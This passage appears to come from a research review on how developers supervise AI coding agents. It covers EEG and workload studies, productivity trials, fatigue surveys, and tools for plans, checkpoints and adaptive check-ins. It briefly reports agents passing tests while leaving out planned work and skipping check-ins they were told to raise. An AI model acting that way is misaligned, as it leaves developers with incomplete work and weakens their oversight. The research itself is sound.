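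But 55% of the students said they understood Copilot's output better, and the average rating was 2.45. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the study did not test what the students had understood. Still, the result is consistent with Balepur and colleagues' finding that students knew less about code an agent had written for them. The students were no more satisfied with OpenHands, and they leaned toward Copilot for future work even though they had solved fewer problems with it.

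Much of the reduction in workload seems to have come from OpenHands doing chores. Students using Copilot spent a lot of time installing the right version of Python and the packages each project needed. One student spent about eight minutes on this. OpenHands did this setup without instructions, and it also ran and debugged the code, which students using Copilot did by hand. Three of the four researchers worked at All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands, but the students' own accounts of the chores make this explanation for the lower workload plausible.

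### EEG readings from eleven students

In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) used EEG headsets to record the brain activity of 11 students between May and September 2026. Each student did two 20-minute sessions, one with Copilot Chat, which proposed changes that the student applied, and one with Cursor's agent, which edited the files itself. Each student worked once on their own project and once on an unfamiliar web application for speedgolf, where they had to add a form for creating a tournament.

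The measure of load uses two rhythms in the EEG signal. Theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) tend to grow stronger at the front of the head when a person holds more in working memory, and alpha waves (8 to 13 cycles per second) tend to grow weaker farther back. Dividing theta power by alpha power gives a ratio, I, that should rise with mental demand. Schutz and colleagues calculated it for every two seconds of work and compared it with the same person's ratio at rest with their eyes open:

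load = ln(I ÷ I at rest)

A load of 0 means the ratio is at its resting level. Because the scale is logarithmic, a load of 0.67 means a ratio about twice the resting level, and 0.94 means about 2.6 times.

| Median load | Copilot Chat | Cursor agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own project | 0.67 (6 people) | 0.94 (3 people) |
| Unfamiliar code | 0.25 (5 people) | 0.49 (6 people) |

The ratio was roughly 30% higher with the agent on both kinds of project. Nobody has established how much extra demand a given rise in the ratio represents, so this doesn't mean the work was 30% harder.

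The gap between the tools was widest while students wrote prompts (0.81 with the agent, 0.39 with chat) and while they tried out the running application (0.74 and 0.45). It was much smaller while they read the AI's output or the code. With the agent, students described larger changes and gave more context in their prompts. Schutz and colleagues also divided each session into cycles, from one prompt to the next, and found that students checked results differently with each tool. They tried out the application in 83% of cycles with the agent and 47% with chat, and read code in about a third of cycles with the agent and about two thirds with chat.

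The difference in how often students read the code was statistically significant. Schutz and colleagues did not test the EEG differences for significance, because electrode problems ruined two of the five recordings of students using the agent on their own projects. They analysed 7,924 two-second readings, but these came from too few people to show how others would respond. The headset's dry electrodes also pick up more noise than laboratory equipment that uses gel.

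A second EEG measure compared alpha power on the left and right sides of the forehead, which some psychologists use as a sign of whether a person is drawn to an activity or wants to withdraw from it. When students worked with the agent, this measure stayed close to neutral, even on their own projects. Schutz and colleagues call this "interest atrophy" and suggest that people care less about a result when they haven't made the changes themselves. They report no ratings of interest to compare with the EEG signal, though, and the students may just have been neither drawn in nor put off while waiting to see whether, for example, a button worked.

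### What changes when the same people are compared

The load figures are harder to interpret than they appear in the table because no student used both tools on the same project. Five students used chat on the unfamiliar code and the agent on their own project, and the other six did the reverse. Comparing figures across a row of the table therefore means comparing different people.

Comparing each group of students across its two sessions gives a different result. In the group of five, median load rose from 0.25 with chat to 0.94 with the agent, although only three of them had usable recordings with the agent. In the group of six, it fell from 0.67 with chat to 0.49 with the agent. Both groups had higher load on their own projects, whichever tool they used there.

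A rough calculation can separate the effect of the tool from that of the project. The change from chat to the agent was +0.69 in one group and −0.18 in the other, an average of about +0.26. The change from unfamiliar code to their own project was +0.69 and +0.18, an average of about +0.44. So the project seems to have mattered more than the tool. This calculation treats the medians as averages for individual people and assumes that the two groups would otherwise have responded alike. One cell has only three people, so one unusual student could change the result.

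Load was also higher on code the students had written themselves, which is odd because familiar code should be easier to work with. Schutz and colleagues suggest that the students tried harder because the project was theirs. If so, the ratio reflects the effort people choose to make as well as the effort a task requires, and a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean the tool made the work harder. The tasks also differed, since everyone built the same form in the speedgolf application but chose which features to add to their own projects.

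### Ratings and brain signals

The two studies' results may differ because Chen and colleagues measured how demanding the work felt, while Schutz and colleagues measured how hard the brain was working. An agent might make work feel easier without reducing the effort. Schutz and colleagues didn't report any load ratings, so their study can't show whether the students felt the difference the headset recorded.

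This explanation is weak on its own, because brain signals in other research don't always show higher load with more AI. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026), 60 students in Italy and Denmark wrote two short Java programs, one with ChatGPT and one without AI, with 20 minutes for each. The ratio of frontal theta to parietal alpha power, which Schutz and colleagues also used, was significantly lower with AI.

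The effect was small, with AI use and task order together explaining only about 2% of the variation in the ratio. It appeared only on the first task, though students blinked more with AI on the second. That may be a sign of lower load, because people tend to blink less when they are concentrating on reading. Heart rate and skin conductance, which Burelli and colleagues could measure only in Italy, did not differ significantly.

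These results don't directly contradict the readings from the agent study, because Burelli and colleagues compared a chat assistant with no AI, while Schutz and colleagues compared an agent with a chat assistant. Chat may be less demanding than working without AI, and an agent may be more demanding than chat. But the two studies interpret the same ratio differently. Schutz and colleagues call a high ratio cognitive load, which sounds undesirable. Burelli and colleagues interpret a low ratio as reduced engagement, which could also be undesirable if the student has stopped thinking about the problem. The ratio alone is not enough to distinguish welcome relief from inattention in either study.

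Ratings don't always favour AI, either. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, studied 22 professionals at the software company SAP, who gave opposite answers in different settings. In sessions at the start and end of the study, they did small tasks such as debugging a Java function or summarising an email, some with Copilot and some without, and rated the workload of each on the NASA-TLX. Compared with working without Copilot, their ratings were roughly a third lower when they used only its chat and about 45% lower when they used only its code suggestions. When they used both in one task, their ratings were no lower than without Copilot.

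Between those sessions, the developers kept a paper log of their normal work. They recorded 445 tasks, including 120 in which they used AI, and rated their cognitive load and productivity for each. They reported higher productivity and significantly higher cognitive load on the tasks with AI.

So a study can get both results without EEG. The log measured only cognitive load, whereas the NASA-TLX also covers frustration and physical demand, and a tool could make a task less frustrating but more mentally demanding. More importantly, the researchers assigned the tasks in the sessions, but the developers decided when to use AI at work. They may have used it for harder tasks, which would have felt demanding anyway. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest instead that switching between the code and the AI added to the load. The log can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers had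 also encouraged everyone to use AI for at least an hour a day, so some may have used it for tasks it didn't suit.

### Tasks that gave the agent different work to do

The tasks may explain more of the disagreement between the agent studies than the measures do. Schutz and colleagues set up every project on the laboratory computer before the session, so their students did not have to do the chores that OpenHands took over for Chen and colleagues' students. This left the agent with less tedious work to remove.

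The students also differed in how much they had to write. Chen and colleagues supplied a written description of each problem, and most students copied it into their tool. Schutz and colleagues gave their students screenshots of the finished form, or let them build features they had listed for their own projects. These students had to write the request themselves, and load differed most between the agent and chat while they were doing so. A developer writing the task description for the sales report bug would be in a similar position.

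Failure could also have affected the ratings. About three quarters of Chen and colleagues' students did not get a correct solution with Copilot in 40 minutes, and some of the load they attributed to Copilot may have come from struggling with a problem they couldn't solve. In Schutz and colleagues' study, task performance did not differ significantly between the tools on either type of project, so the agent did not help participants avoid failure to a comparable degree.

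The tools are harder to compare. OpenHands ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Cursor's agent used Claude Opus 4.6 by default, a much more capable model released a year later. A better model should need fewer corrections, but it can also make larger changes per prompt, which leaves more to check at once. Students in both studies could choose among several models when they used Copilot. Neither study varied only the model, so its effect is unknown.

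The studies also covered different parts of the session. Chen and colleagues' students looked back on the whole experience, including the time the agent spent working without them. One wrote of "just kind of sitting there". Schutz and colleagues analysed only the time that students spent writing prompts, reading or trying out the application, and excluded idle time. If an agent concentrates the developer's work into fewer, more intense minutes, students could truthfully rate the session as easier while the EEG headset showed higher load during those minutes. Neither study measured both, but a later study could collect ratings and EEG from the same people and include the waiting time.

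The EEG result is too uncertain to outweigh the lower workload ratings in the older study, but those ratings come from students who had never used an agent and had a ready-made task description to paste in. Experienced developers who write their own instructions and are responsible for the code might see a much smaller reduction in workload.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Schutz and colleagues use EEG partly because developers misjudge how AI affects their work. The best evidence for this is METR's early 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Burelli and colleagues note that the developers had forecast a 24% speedup and still believed afterward that AI had made them 20% faster.

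The trial shows that people can be wrong about speed, but they may not be equally wrong about effort. Timing a task can show that it took longer than it felt, but there is no comparably direct measure of cognitive load. AI may have made the work easier without making it quicker, and developers may have mistaken ease for speed, but the recorded times can't test this. The students in Chen and colleagues' study seem to have judged speed fairly well. They didn't rate either tool as clearly faster, and the total time per correct solution was similar.

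The slowdown is also out of date for current tools. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers from the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with no effect.

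METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The study therefore lacked the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true speedup is probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI.

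Some participants had trouble reporting how long a task took because they worked on something else while the agent ran. If an agent works for 30 minutes and the developer spends 25 of them on another project, the task could count as 5 minutes or 30. Chen and colleagues faced the same choice when deciding what to count as the user's time. This would have been a smaller problem in the earlier trial because fewer developers used agents, but it now affects any study of asynchronous work that relies on a single figure for time.

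People's own estimates of the benefit have meanwhile become much larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI can make it quick to build things, such as an interactive dashboard, that would not otherwise have seemed worth the time.

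METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also looked more closely at seven people who had estimated a gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public results of the work for two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample was not representative, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. But the results are a reason to treat the higher productivity in the SAP developers' logs as the developers' impression rather than a measurement.

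### Surveys of "AI brain fry"

None of the experiments lasted long enough to show what supervising AI does to people over weeks or months. Surveys can cover this, though they have other weaknesses. In the best known, researchers from the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced what the researchers call "AI brain fry". These workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

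ITPro reports that the figure was 18% among people in software engineering and development, compared with 26% in marketing and about 9% among managers and leaders. Supervision appeared to be the most tiring way of using AI. Fortune (2026) reports that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight put 14% more mental effort into their work and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

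This fits the accounts of developers who run several agents, and Julie Bedard, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune that people felt they had too many decisions to make. But a survey like this can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. People who supervise several AI tools may already have had more demanding jobs. Bedard told Axios that the researchers had seen the problem in people known as high performers, who may also take on more work. beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), which quotes the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review*, reports that employers add to the pressure. Some reward employees for how much AI output they consume, and one counts lines of AI-generated code when it assesses engineers. Employees at these companies might be exhausted from trying to meet such targets rather than from supervising agents.

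The wording of the question makes the cause even harder to establish. The researchers asked whether people had ever experienced "mental fatigue that results from excessive use of" AI tools, interaction with them or oversight of them, so anyone who answered yes was also attributing the fatigue to AI. Because the question used the word "ever", someone who had one bad afternoon counts the same as someone who is fatigued every day. Without a matching question about fatigue from meetings, email or programming by hand, nobody can tell whether 14% is high.

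The comparison between high and low oversight avoids some of these problems, because it uses people's reports of effort and fatigue rather than their explanations of the cause. However, the same people reported both their AI use and their fatigue, and someone already tired may find the same amount of checking more demanding. BCG's own summary, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, says only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

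The survey also found that AI can relieve strain, but press accounts differ on which kind. Axios reports that using AI for repetitive tasks can reduce brain fry. The CHRO Association, an organisation for heads of human resources, says people who used AI this way reported less burnout but not less mental fatigue. Burnout is a lasting state of exhaustion and negative feelings about work, while brain fry is meant to describe a shorter overload. A developer who hands dull maintenance jobs to an agent might therefore like the job more overall but still feel drained after an afternoon of reviewing the results.

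"Oversight" is too broad a category for coding agents. It could mean watching one run closely, reviewing finished pull requests or answering questions from five agents in turn. The figures for high oversight combine all of these, so they can't show whether a developer would be less tired after leaving a run unattended than after watching it.

### Autonomy and asynchrony

The experiments with agents also leave that question open, because they varied how much the AI could do on its own, not whether the person stayed. Autonomy depends on the tool and its settings, and it increases when an agent may edit files instead of suggesting edits, or run commands without approval. Asynchrony depends on the developer's attention. In the sales report example, the agent was equally free to act whether the developer stayed or left.

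Autonomy and asynchronous work often go together, which makes them easy to confuse. A developer can't leave an assistant that stops after every suggestion, so asynchronous work requires some autonomy. But greater autonomy doesn't necessarily make the work asynchronous, because a developer can turn off every approval prompt and still read each edit as it appears.

Moving from chat to an agent also affects the developer differently from leaving an agent to run unattended. When the students in Schutz and colleagues' study moved from chat to an agent, they wrote fuller requests and checked larger changes. Developers who leave an agent running have to do this too, but they also have to switch tasks and catch up afterward, and they gain time for other work. A comparison of an agent with a chat assistant leaves out most of these effects.

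| Study | What differed between conditions | What is known about attention during runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Copilot or an agent | Students had no other assigned task, and watching did not count as user time |
| Schutz and colleagues | Chat or an agent, paired with different projects | Students had one task per session, and the analysis excluded idle time |
| Burelli and colleagues | ChatGPT or no AI | There was no agent to leave |
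| Brandebusemeyer and colleagues, workday logs | AI or no AI, as the developers chose | The logs recorded AI use, not whether anyone watched |
| METR, both trials | AI allowed or not | Some developers in the later trial did other work during runs, by their own choice |

To measure the effect of leaving an agent to work unattended, an experiment would have to randomly assign people to watch or leave the same agent on the same task. A search of one preprint server for papers posted since June 2025 found no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest were two studies from earlier sections. Park and colleagues observed developers using their usual tools, without assigning them to different ways of working. Long and colleagues assigned people to work with or without a display for managing several agents. They describe parallel work as turning waiting time into active supervision,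 so a participant who left one agent usually went on to supervise another.

The missing experiment would be harder to run than it sounds, because if the people who watch can correct the agent, their runs will soon differ from everyone else's and they will have different code to review at the end. Any advantage could then come from a better run or from a better understanding of it. A third group that watches but cannot intervene could separate the two. This group would review the same code as the people who left, so a difference between those groups would show what watching alone contributes.

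The people who leave would also need a standard second task, because people leave mainly to use the time for something else. The researchers would have to measure progress on that task and any time spent getting back into it. They would also need to collect workload ratings for the run, the second task and the review, and plant defects in the code to test how well people checked it. An eye tracker could show whether the people told to watch were looking at the agent, and whether the others kept glancing back.

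Run length should vary too, since leaving a two-minute run is very different from leaving a two-hour one. But METR's recruiting problems could easily recur. Developers who resist giving up AI for half their tasks might also refuse to watch an agent for two hours, and those who agreed would probably be unusually willing to watch.

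## Choosing how closely to follow a run

Developers decide many times a week whether to leave a coding agent unattended, but nobody has measured what they gain or lose by doing so on a given run. A rough calculation can show which quantities matter most, even when its inputs are guesses.

### A break-even sum

Suppose a developer wants to know how many minutes of their own time each accepted change takes. Let T be the length of the run in minutes, and p the probability that the agent needs correcting. The other figures are illustrative, not measured.

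| Developer's minutes | Watching the run | Leaving the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra specification beforehand | 0 | 6 |
| Following the run | T | 0 |
| Getting back into the task | 0 | 4 |
| Review | 5 | 10 |
| Correction, averaged over all runs | 5p | 20p |
| Total | T + 5 + 5p | 20 + 20p |

A developer who watches the run can correct a mistake early, which takes 5 minutes, while one who leaves needs another 20 minutes to specify, resume and review again.

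If p is the probability that a 20-minute run goes wrong, watching it takes 25 + 5p minutes on average and leaving it takes 20 + 20p. The two are equal when p is 1/3, and leaving takes less time below that. For example, leaving takes 24 minutes and watching takes 26 if one run in five goes wrong, but leaving takes 30 and watching takes 27.5 if half of them do.

The length of the run usually determines the better choice, whatever the value of p. A 3-minute run takes at most 13 minutes of the developer's time to watch and at least 20 to leave, so watching is always quicker. A 60-minute run takes at least 65 minutes to watch and at most 40 to leave. The totals are equal when p = (T − 15) ÷ 15, so the chance of a mistake affects the choice only for runs of between 15 and 30 minutes. Since 90% of the requests in Zhu and colleagues' data finished within 6.4 minutes, a developer choosing by these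 totals would have stayed for nearly all of them.

### What the sum leaves out

This calculation treats every minute as equally demanding. If a minute of watching takes half as much effort as a minute of review, watching a 20-minute run takes the equivalent of 15 + 5p minutes, which is always less effort than leaving. The run lengths for which p affects the choice then move up to 30 to 60 minutes. If watching is more tiring than review, as the vigilance research suggests it can be, p matters for shorter runs instead. The calculation also assumes that the developer uses the time away productively.

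It also assumes that a developer who watches will notice every mistake. Suppose they notice only half, and the rest are found in review and take a full 20-minute round each. Watching a 20-minute run then takes the developer 25 + 12.5p minutes, and leaving takes less time until p reaches 2/3. The 6 minutes of extra specification should also prevent some mistakes, so p is probably lower for the developer who leaves.

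The count stops when the developer accepts the change. A developer who skims the code in 3 minutes instead of reading it in 10 appears to save 7 minutes, even if they miss a silent defect that takes a day to find later.

The sum also leaves out learning and the option of writing the code by hand. Of the 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 51% worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, 59% when the job would be faster or easier by hand, and 38% when guiding the agent would take more effort than the task itself.

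The most serious omission is harm that nobody can undo. A 1% chance of damage that takes 40 hours to repair adds an average of 24 minutes per run, which is more time than the developer spends on a successful unattended run. No amount of time can repair some damage, such as a leak of customers' data.

### Conditions that favour staying or leaving

The table changes one figure at a time for the 20-minute run to show how the circumstances of a task affect the choice. The time added by an extra round stays fixed at 20 minutes.

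| Change to the example | Leaving is cheaper when p is below |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 33% |
| The task is clear, so extra specification takes 2 minutes | 60% |
| Good tests cut the later review to 7 minutes | 53% |
| The code is unfamiliar, so resuming takes 8 minutes | 7% |
| Leaving adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of damage that takes 40 hours to repair | 17% |
| The run takes 30 minutes | 100% |

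Developers can also have less reason to watch a run when the code is unfamiliar, because they may not recognise a mistake. They may still want to watch to learn how the code works.

Developers can change some of these conditions instead of adapting to them. Willison sends riskier tasks to agents on remote machines, where the worst likely outcome is a leak of source code. Most of that code is open source, so a leak would do little harm.

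Practitioners follow rules similar to much of this. Goyal (2025), in *The rise of async programming*, sets three requirements for leaving an agent to work alone: a clear definition of the problem, automatic checks and detailed human review. Goyal works on one complex problem synchronously while three or four tasks run in the background, and regularly finds that an agent has solved the completely wrong problem. GitHub recommends its interactive agent for prototyping and its background agent for well-scoped follow-up tasks.

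Other rules put more weight on how much harm a mistake could do. *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code* describes the company's developers working asynchronously on prototypes and features at the edges of the product, and synchronously on core business logic and critical fixes. In one successful asynchronous project, a low-priority set of keyboard shortcuts for Claude Code, the agent wrote about 70% of the final code autonomously. The developers start asynchronous runs from a clean saved version of the project and save checkpoints regularly, so they can return to an earlier version if the agent goes wrong.

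Osmani (2026), in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, closely follows work that involves architecture decisions, ambiguous requirements or tricky restructuring, and gives background agents bounded jobs such as tests, documentation and small bug fixes. Osmani takes a middle approach to changes to data or to interfaces that several parts of a program share, delegating them with checkpoints.

Watching an agent write critical code makes sense if it reveals mistakes that a later review would miss. That is plausible, but in Qiao and colleagues' recordings, developers who monitored more did not clearly pass more tests. A second reviewer or a more thorough test suite might be a better use of that time.

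Kiro, which sells a coding agent, gives almost the opposite advice in *Maximize agent time, minimize your involvement*. It recommends runs of 30 minutes or more with built-in tests, and suggests that developers gradually withdraw until they only set direction and verify outcomes. It argues that mistakes along the way don't matter because the agent keeps correcting itself. This argument depends on checks that can detect important mistakes. In the sales report example, the agent could have repeated its work all night without finding the accounting problem, because no test covered it.

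In practice, how much autonomy developers give agents depends more on the developer than on the type of work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 53% of respondents gave agents high autonomy for testing and 34% for planning, but differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in autonomy. Differences between developers explained 27.6%. The remaining 70% of the variation could include measurement error, as well as sensible adjustments for individual tasks that the survey couldn't detect because a category such as "testing" covers both trivial and critical work.

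### Approving a plan first

A developer can also leave most of a run unattended and check in at a few chosen moments. The earliest is when the agent presents a plan, as Jules does. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor also have a plan mode.

People don't always read these plans. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners for *Waypoint*. Six of them skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or just approved them. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Spending little time on a plan is reasonable when changes are easy to reverse, although another practitioner reported that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

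Felder and colleagues then built a tool, also called Waypoint, that separates a plan into assumptions, decisions and acceptance checks. Developers can comment on each part or edit it. Sixteen developers each planned two features for an existing application, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without help.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
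| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Developers' separate comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
| Developers' requirements that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time for the agent to carry out the plan | 15.0 min | 21.7 min |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Review took more than twice as long with Waypoint, but none of the six NASA-TLX workload ratings differed significantly. Developers felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent proceed (3.88 versus 3.38 out of 5). They did no better on a quiz about the plan and the code.

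Every implementation passed the tests of the features' required behaviour, and so did 16 others that agents produced without a plan, so planning did not improve the tested behaviour on these tasks. It helped with what the tests didn't cover. One agent working from an ordinary plan passed every test but left out the planned web and mobile changes. Of the seven requirements that agents dropped from ordinary plans, six concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. The comparison of 11 out of 18 with 31 out of 33 is only descriptive, because developers asked for different things in the two conditions.

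By the break-even calculation, the developer would recover an extra 9.8 minutes of planning only if it lowered the chance of another 20-minute round by 49 percentage points, or made the final review much shorter. The agent spent part of the 9.8 minutes revising the plan, so planning took up less of the developer's time than that. Careful plan review still seems best suited to large changes. One participant generally skipped planning for small features but would use Waypoint for "large features that touch many files".

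An approved plan doesn't guarantee good code. Felder and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues of 16,991 attempts at programming tasks. In that study, appropriate plans helped agents, but agents did worse with a poor plan than with none. They also often departed from their plans.

### Asking questions early and together

A plan can't cover questions that nobody has thought of, so an agent may also need to ask the developer questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compares two ways of doing this when an agent builds new software from a client's incomplete requirements. The agent either asks all its questions before it writes code or can alternate between asking and coding. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and seven only when the agent could alternate. With another model, the figures were 29 and three. A developer who plans to step away during a run could therefore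 have the agent ask its questions before it starts.

How quickly an answer loses its value depends on what information is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from task descriptions and supplied it at set points during the run. The table gives the average probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied 10% of the way through | Supplied 90% of the way through | Supplied from the start |
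| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The goal, in tool-use tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| The source of the data, in tool-use tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| A rule or limit, in code-repair tasks | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

An agent that doesn't know the goal needs an answer almost immediately. Telling it the goal midway through the run raised success only from 0.40 to 0.44. Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their code-repair results are an exception. The missing fact in the sales report example was also a limit, which suggests that a late answer about the accounting system could still have helped. The code-repair set contained only 18 task variants, though, so the figures are rough.

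The models' questions in the study weren't well timed. When questions were unrestricted, GPT-5.2 sent them in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Newer models may have better timing.

A developer running several agents also has to divide attention among their questions. If each return to a run takes 4 minutes, as in the sum, and one return is enough to answer three questions, grouping them saves 8 minutes. But an agent that needs the first answer may sit idle until the third question arrives. In *Agentic Software Engineering*, Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025) propose an inbox where agents file structured requests for advice, which would make grouping easier. They present it as a vision for future research.

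An agent waiting for a developer's answer can lose less time by working on something else. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. It could ask the developer, search old issues for the answer, or write the parts of the report that don't depend on it. In their model, a question stays in a queue while the agent works or searches, and the agent withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask sooner, since the developer can answer while the agent keeps working.

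Wang and colleagues designed a method that accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other when they need the same person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. It also had the lowest average penalty in a small trial with AI agents doing purchasing tasks.

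The simulations assume that the software knows how likely each search is to succeed and that the person always answers correctly. They also apply a fixed interruption penalty to every question, even when the person answers several in one visit. So although the results support coordinating questions across agents, they can't show how much a developer would save by answering them in batches.

### Checkpoints and alerts

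A checkpoint is a set point in the run where the developer returns to check the work, whether or not the agent has a question. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where to put checkpoints to minimize the time a task takes. They first watched eight people use agents for jobs such as booking travel and editing images. When the result was wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the error, corrected it and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

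The method compares the time each check takes with the expected time for finding an error and redoing the work. The chance that a stretch of work is correct is the product of the chances that each step is correct, so a longer stretch is more likely to contain an error. In one five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the method schedules checks after the second, third and fifth steps.

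Zhou and colleagues tested this with 48 people on simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. Planned checkpoints cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Checkpoints were preferred by 39 participants and the single check by seven, with two undecided.

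These results probably overstate the benefit for a developer who has left the run. The tasks lasted only a few minutes, so participants had no other work to resume after each check. The researchers also placed the checkpoints using error rates that imply only about a third of runs would succeed without correction, and their method uses fewer checks as agents become more reliable.

Whether a checkpoint saves time depends heavily on how long the developer needs to get back into the task. Suppose that takes 4 minutes and looking at the work takes another 2. If the checkpoint catches a mistake, the developer spends 5 minutes correcting it instead of 20 on another round. The checkpoint then saves time on average only if it catches a mistake in more than 40% of runs. If the developer is between tasks anyway and needs only the 2 minutes, the break-even rate falls to about 13%.

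Checkpoints are therefore most useful where the developer would naturally check back and where a mistake would affect a lot of later work. One developer, writing at slhck.info, steps in after the agent has investigated the problem, before major architectural decisions, at handovers between sessions and before releases. At a handover, the agent writes down the goal, the work done, the next steps and any "undocumented gotchas". The developer can question these notes before a new session starts and use them to resume the work days later.

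Another option is to return only when the agent reports that it is blocked. Osmani suggests instructing agents to stop and report if they haven't made significant progress in 15 minutes. The developer then doesn't have to check on a run that is going smoothly, and a stuck agent wastes a limited amount of time. However, an agent that is solving the wrong problem won't report that it is blocked.

Developers want agents to pause in more situations than that. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers wanted the agent to consult them before it edited code that was critical, in live use or important for security, and 57% wanted this when their instructions were ambiguous. An agent can recognise a protected file from a list, but ambiguity is harder to recognise because an agent that has chosen the wrong meaning may not notice that another was possible.

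### Autonomy that changes with risk

The survey suggests that many developers don't look more carefully when the stakes are high. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers of safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. This may be because they use agents more, but the answers give little reason to expect developers to become stricter about approving actions as the risk rises.

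Software could make the adjustment instead. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to check in. The researchers first surveyed 21 engineers. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Hedwig first compares each proposed action with fixed rules, such as a ban on editing production settings. If no rule applies, a small statistical model scores the action using 13 features, including the size and type of the change, how much of the project it affects and how often the developer has refused similar actions. In the demonstration, Hedwig silently approved actions scoring above 0.90. It approved those between 0.20 and 0.90 but listed them for inspection after the run. It stopped to ask the developer only when an action scored below 0.20.

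Each decision changes the scores of similar actions in the same project. Three refusals involving one file make a check-in more likely for that file, while five approvals of changes to another file make it less likely there. The developer can withdraw trust from one part of the project without resetting it for the rest.

To test whether the learning worked, Shukla and colleagues gave Hedwig 20 invented decisions from either a cautious or a permissive developer, each repeated three times. Hedwig then did two small programming tasks with 11 changes in total. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with written instructions describing each developer's preferences. Another AI model judged which changes the developer would have wanted to see.

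| Imagined developer | Check-ins the developer would want | Hedwig's check-ins | Claude Code's check-ins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 wanted | 2, both wanted |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

For the cautious developer, Hedwig caught every change that mattered but interrupted twice unnecessarily, while Claude Code skipped two changes it had been explicitly instructed to raise. For the permissive developer, Claude Code did better, because all four of Hedwig's check-ins were unnecessary. Shukla and colleagues designed Hedwig to keep some checks even for trusted developers, and argue that missing an important change is worse than asking an extra question.

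The test is too small to show which approach is better. Each condition ran once, on two routine tasks, and a different judge might have labelled the changes differently. The comparison also left out Claude Code's built-in permission prompts, since these don't depend on the developer's preferences. No real developers took part, so nobody knows whether Hedwig reduces their workload or whether its six check-ins would have come at convenient moments.

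Hedwig also doesn't yet account for whether a change can be undone, although an irreversible change is one of the best reasons to interrupt someone. In the demonstration, the model's own confidence gained more weight than any other feature, but it is a poor guide when an agent is confidently wrong.

Software that learns from approvals may also mistake routine approvals for careful ones. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews each change, but a developer who pauses before approving may be reading the change or looking at something else. If the software gets this wrong, it will ask less often in the places where nobody has been checking.
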